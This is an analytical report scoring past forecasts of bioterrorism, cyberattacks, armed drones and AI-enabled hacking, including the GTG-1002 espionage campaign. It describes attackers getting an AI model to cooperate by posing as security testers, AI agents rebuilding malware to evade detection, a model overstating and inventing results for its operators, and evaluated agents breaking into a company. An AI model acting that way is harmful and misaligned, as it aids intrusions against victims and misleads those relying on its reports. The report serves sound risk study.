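Most of the means are well above the medians because a minority of experts gave very high figures. Of the 79 who answered the ten-year biological question, four put the chance at 97% or more and three put it below 4%. The chemical forecast is hard to score because insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine in 2007. Dozens of people died, but mostly from the explosions, and Lugar's wording doesn't make clear whether such an attack counts.

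The WMD Commission, set up by Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, made a bolder forecast in December 2008. It thought that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would attack somewhere with a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013 (quoted in the commission's *The Clock Is Ticking*). The WMD Commission (2010) repeated the forecast in January 2010 and added that the weapon would more likely be biological.

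According to the Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism*, the commission's report did not explain in its more than 100 pages how its members had reached this judgement, beyond saying that they had talked to many experts. The attack they had in mind was also smaller than the headlines implied. Commissioner Henry Sokolski said in an interview, reported in the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, that the forecast rested on a government estimate under which an attack could be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people".

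The highest figure came from a later study, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (2015). Boddie, Watson and colleagues asked 59 people from government, universities and industry for the probability of a biological attack affecting at least 100 people within ten years, and let them revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. The answers still ranged from 1% to 100%, with a mean of 57.5%, according to Climateer Invest's *Risk* (2015).

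### The attacks on record

Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*, examined 565 incidents from 1990 to 2020 in which non-state groups or individuals used, planned or threatened to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Biological agents were involved in 123 of the incidents, which killed 19 people and injured 59. Chemical agents killed 965. A stricter count in *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019.

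These totals settle most of the biological forecasts. All the attacks in 31 years killed 19 people, some of them in 2001, so no attack between 2005 and 2015 can have caused "numerous fatalities". No attack up to 2020 affected 100 people either, at least if "affected" means killed or injured. Boddie and colleagues' forecast window ran to 2025, and no attack of that size is publicly known from its second half.

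The commission's forecast failed on any ordinary reading of "weapon of mass destruction". It came closer on Sokolski's reading, because in the spring of 2013 Americans mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and other officials, though nobody died.

The deadliest biological attack in the database came before Lugar wrote to his experts. In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people and sickening 17. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation into 2001 Anthrax* names Bruce Ivins as the sole attacker. Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case*. The finding was never tested in court because, according to the FBI, Ivins took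 his own life before prosecutors could charge him.

The 2001 anthrax letters showed that biological terrorism could kill, which may be why later forecasts were so high. But if investigators were right that Bruce Ivins mailed the letters, they are weak evidence that terrorists could do the same, because he already had the training, the laboratory and a legitimate reason to handle the organism. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued in its 2010 reply to the commission that the laboratory behind the anthrax was far beyond anything a terrorist group could build.

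### Why a rich and determined group failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best-documented case of outsiders attempting the same thing. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, some two dozen properties and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, its leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered a biological programme after the cult's humiliation in the 1990 parliamentary election. Members sprayed large quantities of what they believed to be a deadly toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody fell ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. An attempt with anthrax in 1993 also harmed no one. The cult did kill with sarin, a chemical nerve agent, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

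Bleek thinks the cult probably never possessed a dangerous organism and would have struggled at every later step even with one. The head of its biological work had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed the cult's surviving members in prison. At the launch of their study, he said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Recent trials of AI help in biology try to measure this kind of practical skill.

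The way the cult was run also hindered its weapons work. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves, and projects started and stopped on Asahara's whims. To hide their work, the cult's leaders avoided ordinary suppliers, apparently for fear that police would trace an order, and they dismantled their weapons facilities in 1990 because they expected a raid. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, finds that such intangible obstacles held back small programmes just as they held back large state ones. Secrecy is especially damaging because it stops people from sharing what they know.

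Researchers disagree about how much one strange cult's failure shows about other groups. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the failure of such a well-funded and motivated group as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than people had claimed. Bleek agrees that it is harder than people often say, but puts as much weight on the cult's bungling, which a more competent group might avoid. Asahara himself concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

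### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, a speech given in New York on 11 October 2012, the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described hostile states or extremists using computer networks to derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate city water supplies and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country (Panetta, 2012). He said that several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor", which he defined as "an attack that would cause physical destruction and the loss of life" and that would paralyse the nation. Garamone (2012), in *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense*, reports that Panetta had used the term many times before, including in Congress.

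Panetta gave no date or probability, so nobody can show that his warning was wrong. As a precedent, he cited Shamoon, a virus that had wiped more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company two months earlier. He called it probably the most destructive attack on a private business so far. *Why "Cyber Pearl Harbor" Won't Be Like Pearl Harbor At All* (Husick and Turzanski, 2012) called his warning "embarrassingly late" and said it lacked both realism and imagination.

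Since then, attackers have done most of the things in Panetta's definition separately and on a smaller scale. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In 2017, the Russian malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion. A ransomware attack in 2021 led Colonial Pipeline to close the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast for several days. After criminals disabled a blood-testing service for London hospitals in 2024, one of the hospital trusts found that the delay in test results had contributed to a patient's death.

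No publicly known cyberattack has killed people in large numbers or paralysed a country the size of the United States. A forecast of costly disruption, with deaths that are rare and hard to trace, would have come true within a few years. Panetta's phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" combined that fairly likely outcome with a much less likely one, and anyone preparing only for the catastrophe would have been unprepared for the disruption that occurred.

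### Armed drones

The idea of terrorists using drones is also old. *Remotely Piloted Innovation* (Rassler, 2016) traces it to 1993, when Aum Shinrikyo experimented with a remote-controlled helicopter as a way to spread sarin but never used it in an attack. In July 2002, Christopher Bolkcom, an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, was among the first to discuss publicly why drones might appeal to terrorists. The early warnings seem to have included no dates, so the threat was late only in the sense that people had worried about it for a long time.

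Its milestones are easier to date:

- **Shown in a test:** in December 2008 an American hobbyist fired a handgun from a remote-controlled helicopter that he had bought over the counter.
- **First confirmed use:** in August 2016 the Lebanese group Hezbollah reportedly dropped two small bombs from a modified commercial drone in Syria. On 2 October a small Islamic State drone carrying a bomb killed two Kurdish fighters, in what the Jamestown Foundation's *Entering the Era of Unmanned Terrorism* calls possibly the first successful attack of its kind.
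- **Routine use:** Islamic State was arming commercial drones on a large scale before 2018, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *On the Horizon*.

Commercial drones took almost eight years to go from the hobbyist's test to the first deaths, and at most two more to reach routine use. Hezbollah sent a drone loaded with explosives towards Israel in 2006, but Israeli forces shot it down, and the group could draw on Iranian military technology. The remaining milestone, measured help to a realistic user, has no obvious date because nobody appears to have run such a study.

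The Combating Terrorism Center describes 2018 to 2024 as a plateau, because most groups copied Islamic State's methods without improving on them much. The number of groups using those methods rose steeply over the same period. ACLED, which records political violence, counts 469 non-state armed groups that had attacked with drones in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025 (*What's driving conflict today*, 2025). The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reports that ACLED recorded one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025.

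More than 90% of non-state drone attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*. A forecast of drone attacks in Western cities would still look premature, although Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, finds that individuals and small cells are attempting them more often.

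By 2012, years of warnings about armed drones and biological terrorism had been followed by little more than failed plots, so a sceptic could have dismissed both threats for the same reason. Manufacturers then began selling cheap, capable drones to anyone, which removed most of the need for skill. No comparable product removed the need for laboratory skill in the years these forecasts covered. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence of safety if a commercial product could soon remove the obstacle holding attackers back.

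### Did the warnings prevent the attacks?

A forecast of what will happen already allows for the countermeasures the forecaster expects, so only prevention beyond those expectations can excuse a miss. The argument that governments listened to the forecasters has some force, since the US budget for biological defence was nearly 11 times larger thirteen years after the anthrax letters than before them, as Tin and colleagues note. But most of that growth came before 2005, so Lugar's experts knew about it when they answered, and 79% of them thought their own governments were spending too little.

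The commission hedged by forecasting an attack "unless" the world acted with enough urgency. Its members repeated the forecast in January 2010, more than a year into the five-year window, so they evidently didn't think the world had done so yet. Crediting prevention would therefore require finding the decisive action in the remaining four years.

Aum Shinrikyo's history also counts against this defence. The authorities did not notice the cult's attacks in 1990. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building, and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The cult failed without anyone stopping it. Fear of the police did make its work slower and clumsier, but that was an indirect effect of ordinary policing and had nothing to do with warnings about biological weapons.

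Congress never passed the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which Panetta wanted. President Obama issued a weaker executive order in 2013, and many companies improved their defences over the following years, so prevention may explain part of the outcome. It cannot explain all of it, because attackers still often got into hospitals, pipelines and power companies.

The defence is most plausible for nuclear terrorism. A nuclear bomb requires scarce material that can be locked up, and the programme that Senators Lugar and Sam Nunn began in 1991 paid to secure such material and to destroy 6,624 warheads. Spending on biological defence has had more mixed effects. Much of it went to laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and the commission itself worried about their security. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the worst attack on record came from one of these laboratories.

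### Can a quiet decade refute a 20% forecast?

An event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five, so the lack of an attack is little evidence against the median answer to Lugar's biological question. Readers often miss this. In December 2009, the weapons policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid, but the median expert had given a biological attack only a 10% chance of happening in that time.

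The median was also close to what history supported. Of 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014 listed in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, only the anthrax letters killed anyone. In 2005 a forecaster could therefore look back on 33 years without an attack that killed more than five people. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. If it has not happened in n years, the chance that it will happen at least once in the next m years is:

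m / (n + m + 1) = 10 / (33 + 10 + 1) = 23%

The rule probably overestimates the chance of rare events, because it starts by assuming that every yearly probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Even so, it shows that 20% was not alarmist.

The 57.5% mean from 2015 is harder to justify. Only one attack since the early 1970s had clearly met the condition of 100 people affected. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon gave about 750 people food poisoning. One such attack in 43 years implies a chance of about 21% per decade. To reach 57.5%, the participants would have needed to think the danger had roughly tripled, perhaps because of advances in biology.

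The higher the probability a forecast gave to a biological attack, the more a decade without one counts against it. Someone who said 5% gave a 95% chance of no attack, compared with 80% for someone who said 20%. The outcome favours the 5% forecast over the 20% forecast by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which is almost no evidence. It favours the 5% forecast over those of the four experts who said 97% or more by a factor of at least 30.

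Several quiet forecasts together say more. If the mean answers to Lugar's biological, nuclear and dirty-bomb questions were right, and so was the 57.5%, the chance of seeing none of the four attacks would be:

0.674 × 0.708 × 0.602 × 0.425 = 12%

A forecaster who gave each of the four attacks a 5% chance would have put the chance that none of them happened at 81%, nearly seven times higher. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the calculation treats the attacks as independent, and a shortage of capable terrorists would prevent all of them.

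Lugar also asked the same experts how many countries would newly acquire nuclear weapons. Their median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and no other country has acquired nuclear weapons since. For the ten-year forecast, 69 of 77 experts guessed too high, as did 60 of 63 for the twenty-year forecast. The comparison is loose, because a state's decision to build a bomb has little to do with a terrorist's ability to make a weapon. But it suggests that these experts tended to overestimate how fast dangerous weapons spread, which bad luck on a few one-off events would not explain.

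## Did AI-enabled hacking arrive when forecasters said it would?

Forecasters have predicted AI-enabled hacking both too early and too late. In 2018 a group of researchers thought it plausible that attackers would use AI to find software flaws and automate break-ins by 2023, but the first well-documented case came in 2025. A Finnish forecast in 2022 was that AI would not plan its own attack campaigns until after 2027, but by September 2025 an AI agent was doing most of the work in one campaign, although people still directed it. Forecasts about simpler uses, such as phishing emails, were more accurate.

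### The Finnish forecast of December 2022

Finland's transport and communications agency commissioned the most detailed of these forecasts from the security company WithSecure and published it on 13 December 2022. In *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks*, Aksela, Marchal and colleagues (2022) sorted malicious uses of AI into three periods. Within two years, they expected attackers to use AI for impersonation, password theft and spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to one victim). Two to five years out, they expected it to help attackers gather information on targets, evade detection, discover software flaws and automate campaigns. They expected self-planned campaigns and autonomous malware (malicious software that decides its own next steps) to take more than five years.

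The order depended largely on where the AI would have to run. Attackers carry out the early steps of an attack on their own computers, where they can adjust a model by trial and error. Many of those steps also target people, and attackers could adapt ordinary chatbots, voice assistants and marketing tools for that purpose. Aksela and colleagues expected malware to carry out the later steps on the victim's computer, where failed attempts could set off alarms.

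They gave three technical reasons for putting autonomy so far off:

- **Code generation:** AI models could produce convincing images and speech, but they struggled with content that has strict formatting rules, such as computer code and network traffic.
- **Training:** Autonomous malware would probably need reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards over a very large number of attempts. It was hard to define sensible rewards, and a model that practised on a real victim's system would probably be detected or break something.
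- **Size:** The models would be too large and need too much computing power to run inside malware on an ordinary computer.

Aksela and colleagues also expected attackers to have little reason to adopt AI while their existing methods still worked. They found little evidence of AI-enabled attacks at the time, and the only confirmed cases were impersonations, including a 2019 phone call in which criminals used a cloned voice to obtain $243,000. They warned that other uses of AI could easily go unnoticed because investigators rarely see the attackers' own computers.

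### How autonomous was the 2025 espionage campaign?

The most important test of these forecasts is GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic estimates that its model, Claude, did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The human attackers chose the targets and approved the main escalations: exploiting a flaw, using stolen credentials to move deeper into a network, and taking data out. They got Claude to cooperate by posing as security firm employees testing their clients' defences.

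Two examples in Anthropic's account help explain the percentage. In one, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the systems behind it, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes on it. Even if Claude took the shortest time in each range and the operator took the longest, the operator's share of the time was only:

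10 / (60 + 10) = 20 / (120 + 20) = 14%

The estimate is therefore plausible as a measure of labour, but it measures control poorly because someone can decide in a ten-minute review whether an attack goes ahead.

Critics thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated the AI's independence, and that the case mostly confirmed what security professionals already knew about AI speeding up attacks, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also describes disagreement over how autonomous the operation was. Some researchers pointed to its low success rate, since Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions among roughly 30 targets. The Stack reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious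 studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

LeCun's charge is about motive and doesn't show that any finding was false. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its models, and its 2025 account contained no network addresses or file signatures that outsiders could have used to look for the intruders. The account also includes evidence against full autonomy. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

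Anthropic does not seem to have answered the critics point by point. The nearest thing to a reply is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026 and gives technical indicators for several groups. It describes similar methods among spies, criminals and political activists:

- A Russian-speaking espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents rebuilt the malware until it went undetected.
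- In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, many of them connected with European politics, and got into at least 14.
- A criminal linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software provider and took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 corporate networks, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, as the critics had emphasised. But these cases make it harder to argue that AI added little more than speed, since one person can now run operations that used to need a team. Microsoft separately described the Russian-speaking group's hotel Wi-Fi attacks, which supports Anthropic's account of the method but not necessarily of AI's role in it. The cases do not show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic selected notable cases and can see only how its own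 models are used.

### Scoring the Finnish forecast

The table below dates each use of AI by its first confirmed appearance in a real attack. Attackers may have started earlier.

Part of the evidence for the simpler uses comes from *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published on 24 January 2024. The centre's analysts, who have access to classified intelligence, judged that attackers were already using AI for phishing and reconnaissance (researching a target before an attack). The evidence for evasion and disguised malware comes from Guru and colleagues' study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

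| Use of AI | Forecast period | First confirmed use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | By December 2024 | 2019 | Already happening |
| Spear phishing | By December 2024 | By January 2024 | On time |
| Password and credential theft | By December 2024 | No clear case | Undecided |
| Information gathering | December 2024 to December 2027 | By January 2024 | Early |
| Evasion of detection | December 2024 to December 2027 | By March 2026 | On time |
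| Discovery of software flaws | December 2024 to December 2027 | September 2025 | On time |
| Campaign automation | December 2024 to December 2027 | September 2025 | On time |
| Disguising malware | After December 2027 | By March 2026 | Early |
| Self-planned campaigns | After December 2027 | September 2025, with human approval | Early or open, depending on the reading |
| Autonomous malware | After December 2027 | None confirmed | Open |

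Five of the ten predictions have come true so far, counting impersonation as correct. Two uses arrived earlier than predicted, and self-planned campaigns are a third if GTG-1002 counts as one. Accuracy among settled cases is 5/8 (63%) if it counts, and 5/7 (71%) under a stricter reading that requires the AI to plan the whole campaign. Credential theft is hard to settle because a guessed password looks the same however the attacker guessed it. It is also the only use that may have arrived late, so every clear error was a use arriving early, which is more dangerous for defenders.

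Code generation was the first of the three obstacles that AI overcame. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 13 days before the Finnish agency published its forecast, and it could write short working programs. Programmers could already buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Guru and colleagues found that 560 of the 832 banned accounts (67%) had used Claude to develop malware and that 65% had used it to disguise files or information.

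The training obstacle mattered less than expected because attackers used models that companies had already trained. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that AI development favours skills whose results are easy to check, such as coding. Companies could train models on these skills in their own laboratories, where failed attempts did little harm. Aksela and colleagues wrongly assumed that autonomy would require training a model inside a victim's network, which they correctly judged to be difficult.

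The size obstacle still applies to malware that carries its own language model, which Sophos considered theoretical as of mid-2026. But attackers don't need to put the model on the victim's computer. In GTG-1002, they ran Claude Code on a machine they controlled. Malware can also query a model over the internet. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported LameHug, malware that sent prewritten prompts to an online language model and ran the Windows commands the model returned. The commands collected information about the computer and copied documents.

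LameHug, malware that uses some AI, appeared before the end of 2027. It was not autonomous in the Finnish forecasters' sense, because its developers had decided in advance what to ask the AI for. A defender who relied on the forecast's long-term category could still have been caught unprepared, because the forecasters treated adding AI to malware and making malware autonomous as nearly the same problem.

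The expectation that attackers would stay with conventional methods as long as these worked was partly right. The attacks that Anthropic described in September 2026 mostly relied on familiar techniques, such as phishing, using stolen credentials and exploiting unpatched devices. But AI reduced the labour these techniques required, which gave attackers a reason to adopt it while the techniques still worked.

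The Finnish forecast has been more accurate about the order of developments than about their dates, at least for more common use. Guru and colleagues found that only 54 of the banned accounts (6.5%) used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network (lateral movement). Most attackers still used it mainly for preparation, as Aksela and colleagues had expected. But the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second, and attackers increasingly asked for help inside networks. Better detection may explain some of that increase.

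Aksela and colleagues also expected states to use AI first and less skilled attackers to follow within five years. The gap was much shorter for largely automated intrusions. The state campaign, GTG-1002, took place in September 2025, and the lone activist was using similar methods by the following spring. The activist could also use publicly available attack software that the state campaign had not used, so skill was not the only difference between them.

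### The 2018 scenarios came too soon

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covered AI technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or were plausible within five years, which gives a deadline of February 2023. It presented eight digital scenarios, explicitly not as definitive forecasts, because some might prove technically impossible or never happen. The scenarios therefore cannot be wrong in the way a firm prediction can, but readers can still check how many came true by the deadline.

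Six of the eight scenarios involved using AI to attack people or computers, and the other two involved attacks on AI systems. Two months before the deadline, Aksela and colleagues knew of only one kind of confirmed attack using AI, the impersonations. The impersonations partly fulfil the scenario about automated deception, which also included tailored phishing and chatbots that win a victim's trust. There was no confirmed attack in which AI had found software flaws, automated the hacking, chosen the most profitable victims or handled routine criminal work such as talking to ransomware victims. People had suspected that AI controlled an attack that flooded the TaskRabbit website with traffic, but Aksela and colleagues found no serious evidence for this.

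The first well-documented real case of the 2018 scenarios about software flaws and automated hacking was a campaign in September 2025, about two and a half years after the deadline. It came more than two years before the Finnish forecast's earliest date for campaigns that AI plans itself. The 2018 researchers may have given too much weight to early demonstrations, and the Finnish researchers may have assumed that the technical limits of 2022 would last longer than they did.

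In 2016 the security company ZeroFox showed that a program called SNAP_R could write tailored phishing tweets four times as fast as a person and get more clicks. The same year, the US military research agency DARPA held a contest in which programs automatically attacked one another while defending themselves. About seven and a half years passed between ZeroFox's test and the British assessment that attackers were using AI for phishing. For finding and exploiting flaws, about nine years passed between DARPA's contest and the GTG-1002 campaign. The 2016 programs used quite different technology from modern language models, so these lead times are weak evidence of how quickly an attack shown with a current model might spread.

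Security professionals had expected AI-enabled attacks even sooner. Brundage and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 62% of respondents at the Black Hat security conference expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. The earliest confirmed attack that Aksela and colleagues describe dates from July 2019, about a year after that period ended. The survey result cannot be converted into a Brier score, because 62% is the share of respondents who said yes, not a probability that any of them gave.

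### The British and TRM Labs forecasts

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted that over the next two years AI would help attackers most with phishing and other deception, especially unskilled attackers. It considered more advanced uses unlikely before 2025, and none is publicly known from before then. NCSC also thought it almost certain that AI would increase the number and impact of attacks. That is much harder to check, because nobody knows what attacks would have happened without AI.

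NCSC estimated AI uplift separately for three groups of attackers. For lateral movement, it predicted minimal uplift for the two more capable groups and none for novices. The estimate for states looks too low, since Claude did much of the lateral movement in GTG-1002, four months before the forecast's two-year period ended. The study by Guru and colleagues also suggests that less skilled attackers were starting to use AI inside networks. But nobody compared these attackers with similar attackers using other tools, so the uplift is unknown.

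NCSC assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, meaning a system advanced enough to change society. If nobody has agreed what would count as such a breakthrough, forecasters can blame almost any error on one. The GTG-1002 attackers did not obviously need a breakthrough, because they combined a commercially available coding agent with ordinary hacking tools.

In May 2025, the NCSC's second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said that skilled attackers would need to remain involved. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign only four months later. The campaign came close to contradicting the forecast, but people still chose the targets and approved the main steps. As far as the public record shows, people have kept that role in later attacks.

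The part of the NCSC forecast about skill looks weaker. In several of the criminal break-ins that Anthropic investigated, operators gave the AI a general goal and often did not understand the victim's systems. It is unclear from the NCSC's wording whether this contradicts the forecast, since an attacker may be skilled at extortion without knowing much about cloud databases. The forecast's deadline is also unclear, because "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

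On the scale that British government analysts use, "unlikely" means a probability of about 25% to 35%, so the British estimate allowed for a real chance of being wrong. At 30%, its squared error will be 0.09 if no fully automated attack occurs before the deadline and 0.49 if one does. A forecast of 5% would do slightly better in the first case and much worse in the second, with an error of about 0.90. NCSC warned separately that "technical surprise is likely", which was sensible but is too general to score.

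TRM Labs expected that autonomous cybercrime might cause disruption within a year or two of February 2025. The ShinyHunters case is a better test of this forecast than GTG-1002 because the attackers were criminals who wanted money. Anthropic published the case in September 2026, within the two-year window, but did not date the theft precisely enough to show whether it happened within the first year.

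TRM Labs had described a larger change, in which AI agents might replace the affiliates who carry out attacks for ransomware groups and the brokers who sell them access to networks. People still buy and sell stolen access, and the operators in Anthropic's criminal cases bought, sold or stole it themselves. A first case of largely automated theft therefore supports the direction of the forecast but doesn't show that agents have replaced affiliates or brokers.

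| Source and prediction | Deadline | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues: AI automates deception | February 2023 | Criminals used cloned voices from 2019 | Partly on time |
| Brundage and colleagues: AI finds flaws for attackers | February 2023 | First well-documented case in September 2025 | Late |
| Brundage and colleagues: more sophisticated automated hacking | February 2023 | First well-documented case in September 2025 | Late |
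| Brundage and colleagues: AI imitates human visitors to overload websites | February 2023 | Suspicion but no confirmed case by December 2022 | Not by the deadline |
| Brundage and colleagues: AI handles routine criminal tasks | February 2023 | No confirmed case by December 2022 | Not by the deadline |
| Brundage and colleagues: AI selects profitable victims | February 2023 | No confirmed case by December 2022 | Not by the deadline |
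| NCSC (2024): advanced uses unlikely before 2025 | End of 2024 | No publicly known case | Correct |
| NCSC (2024): little or no uplift in lateral movement | January 2026 | Claude did much of this work in GTG-1002 | Probably wrong |
| NCSC (2025): wider access to AI hacking tools highly likely | 2027 | States, criminals and activists used similar tools | Correct |
| NCSC (2025): fully automated advanced attacks unlikely | 2027 | People still chose targets and reviewed results | Open |
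| TRM Labs: disruption by criminal AI agents | February 2026 or 2027 | Anthropic reported largely automated thefts in September 2026 | Partly correct |

The table leaves out the two 2018 scenarios about attacks on AI systems. It also gives cautious and specific predictions the same weight, so a simple success rate would mean little. "Wider access to AI hacking tools" was much easier to predict than which group would use them, for what purpose and in which year.

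Forecasts that combine several events are especially easy to get wrong. In 2025 the *State of AI Report*, an annual review, predicted that an attack using deepfakes or AI agents would cause the first NATO or UN emergency debate on AI security. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades the prediction as partly correct. The UN Security Council took up AI risks on 23 September 2026, but there was no clear evidence that an attack had caused an emergency debate. The prediction required both a serious attack and a particular political response, so it could fail even if AI-enabled hacking became more dangerous.

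One of the review's open predictions for 2027 is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading company's closed model. Weights are the numerical values a model learns in training, and someone with all of them could run a copy. Anthropic has already described a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days while seeking access to an unreleased Claude model. The criminal failed, and access to the model would have been much less than having its weights. The review has counted 48% of its graded predictions since 2018 as hits, but most of them concern business, research or politics, so that rate is little guide to whether this one will come true.

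### Can tests of AI models give an earlier warning?

Tests can show what a model can do before attackers use it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Guru and colleagues say the model's ability to find and exploit flaws approaches that of the most skilled human researchers.

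Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. The record on ordinary software flaws suggests that the jump in exploitation matters more for predicting attacks.

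Extending the earlier trend would have put a model with Mythos Preview's exploitation ability at around November 2026. That is an error of seven months, much smaller than the older forecasts' errors of more than two years. But the comparison favors the trend, because it predicts performance in tests, usually over a short period, while the older forecasts were about what attackers would do several years later.

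The first confirmed misuse of a model like Mythos may come much later than the first successful test. As of August 2026, Anthropic had found no malicious hacking with Mythos or its counterpart, Claude Fable. All the hackers it described had used less capable Claude models, so a forecaster who watched only the most capable models would have missed most of the danger that year. Limited access and stronger safeguards may have kept criminals from using the newer models, but attackers were also doing well enough with the models they already had.

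AI systems can also cause break-ins without anyone misusing them. According to CSIS, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Taxonomies based on stages of misuse did not cover such a case.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete without help, measured by the time a human expert would need. This may be a useful leading indicator. A model that can complete a one-hour task may be able to find a simple flaw, while a break-in that takes an expert several days requires many steps to go right. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the institute found this length to be doubling every few months.

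Small differences in the doubling time matter a great deal over a forecast as long as the Finnish one. If it is six months, the length increases by a factor of 64 in three years:

2^(36/6) = 64

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 512 in three years. Progressing from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks would take about 5.3 doublings, or 21 months at that rate and 32 months if each doubling takes six months. Even with a reliable measurement, forecasters who did not know which rate would continue would face almost a year of uncertainty.

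It is harder to decide which task length marks a real danger. Claude worked for hours between human approvals in Anthropic's examples, but that was the model's working time, and an expert might have needed far longer for the same work. Test tasks may also lack defenders who notice an intrusion and respond. Evaluators could calibrate the measure by testing the exact models that attackers used in GTG-1002 and later cases, with the same tools, and recording the longest tasks the models could complete. They could then look for the task lengths at which attackers start to succeed, although a handful of investigated campaigns would give only a rough estimate.

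## Do AI biology test results predict practical help to an attacker?

A high score on a biology test is weak evidence that an untrained attacker could make use of an AI model. Models caught up with leading virologists on a difficult written test about five years before most forecasters expected. But novices who used similar models in a laboratory completed the main tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. Forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate.

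### The test that AI passed early

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can advise someone whose virology experiment has gone wrong. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 included an image.

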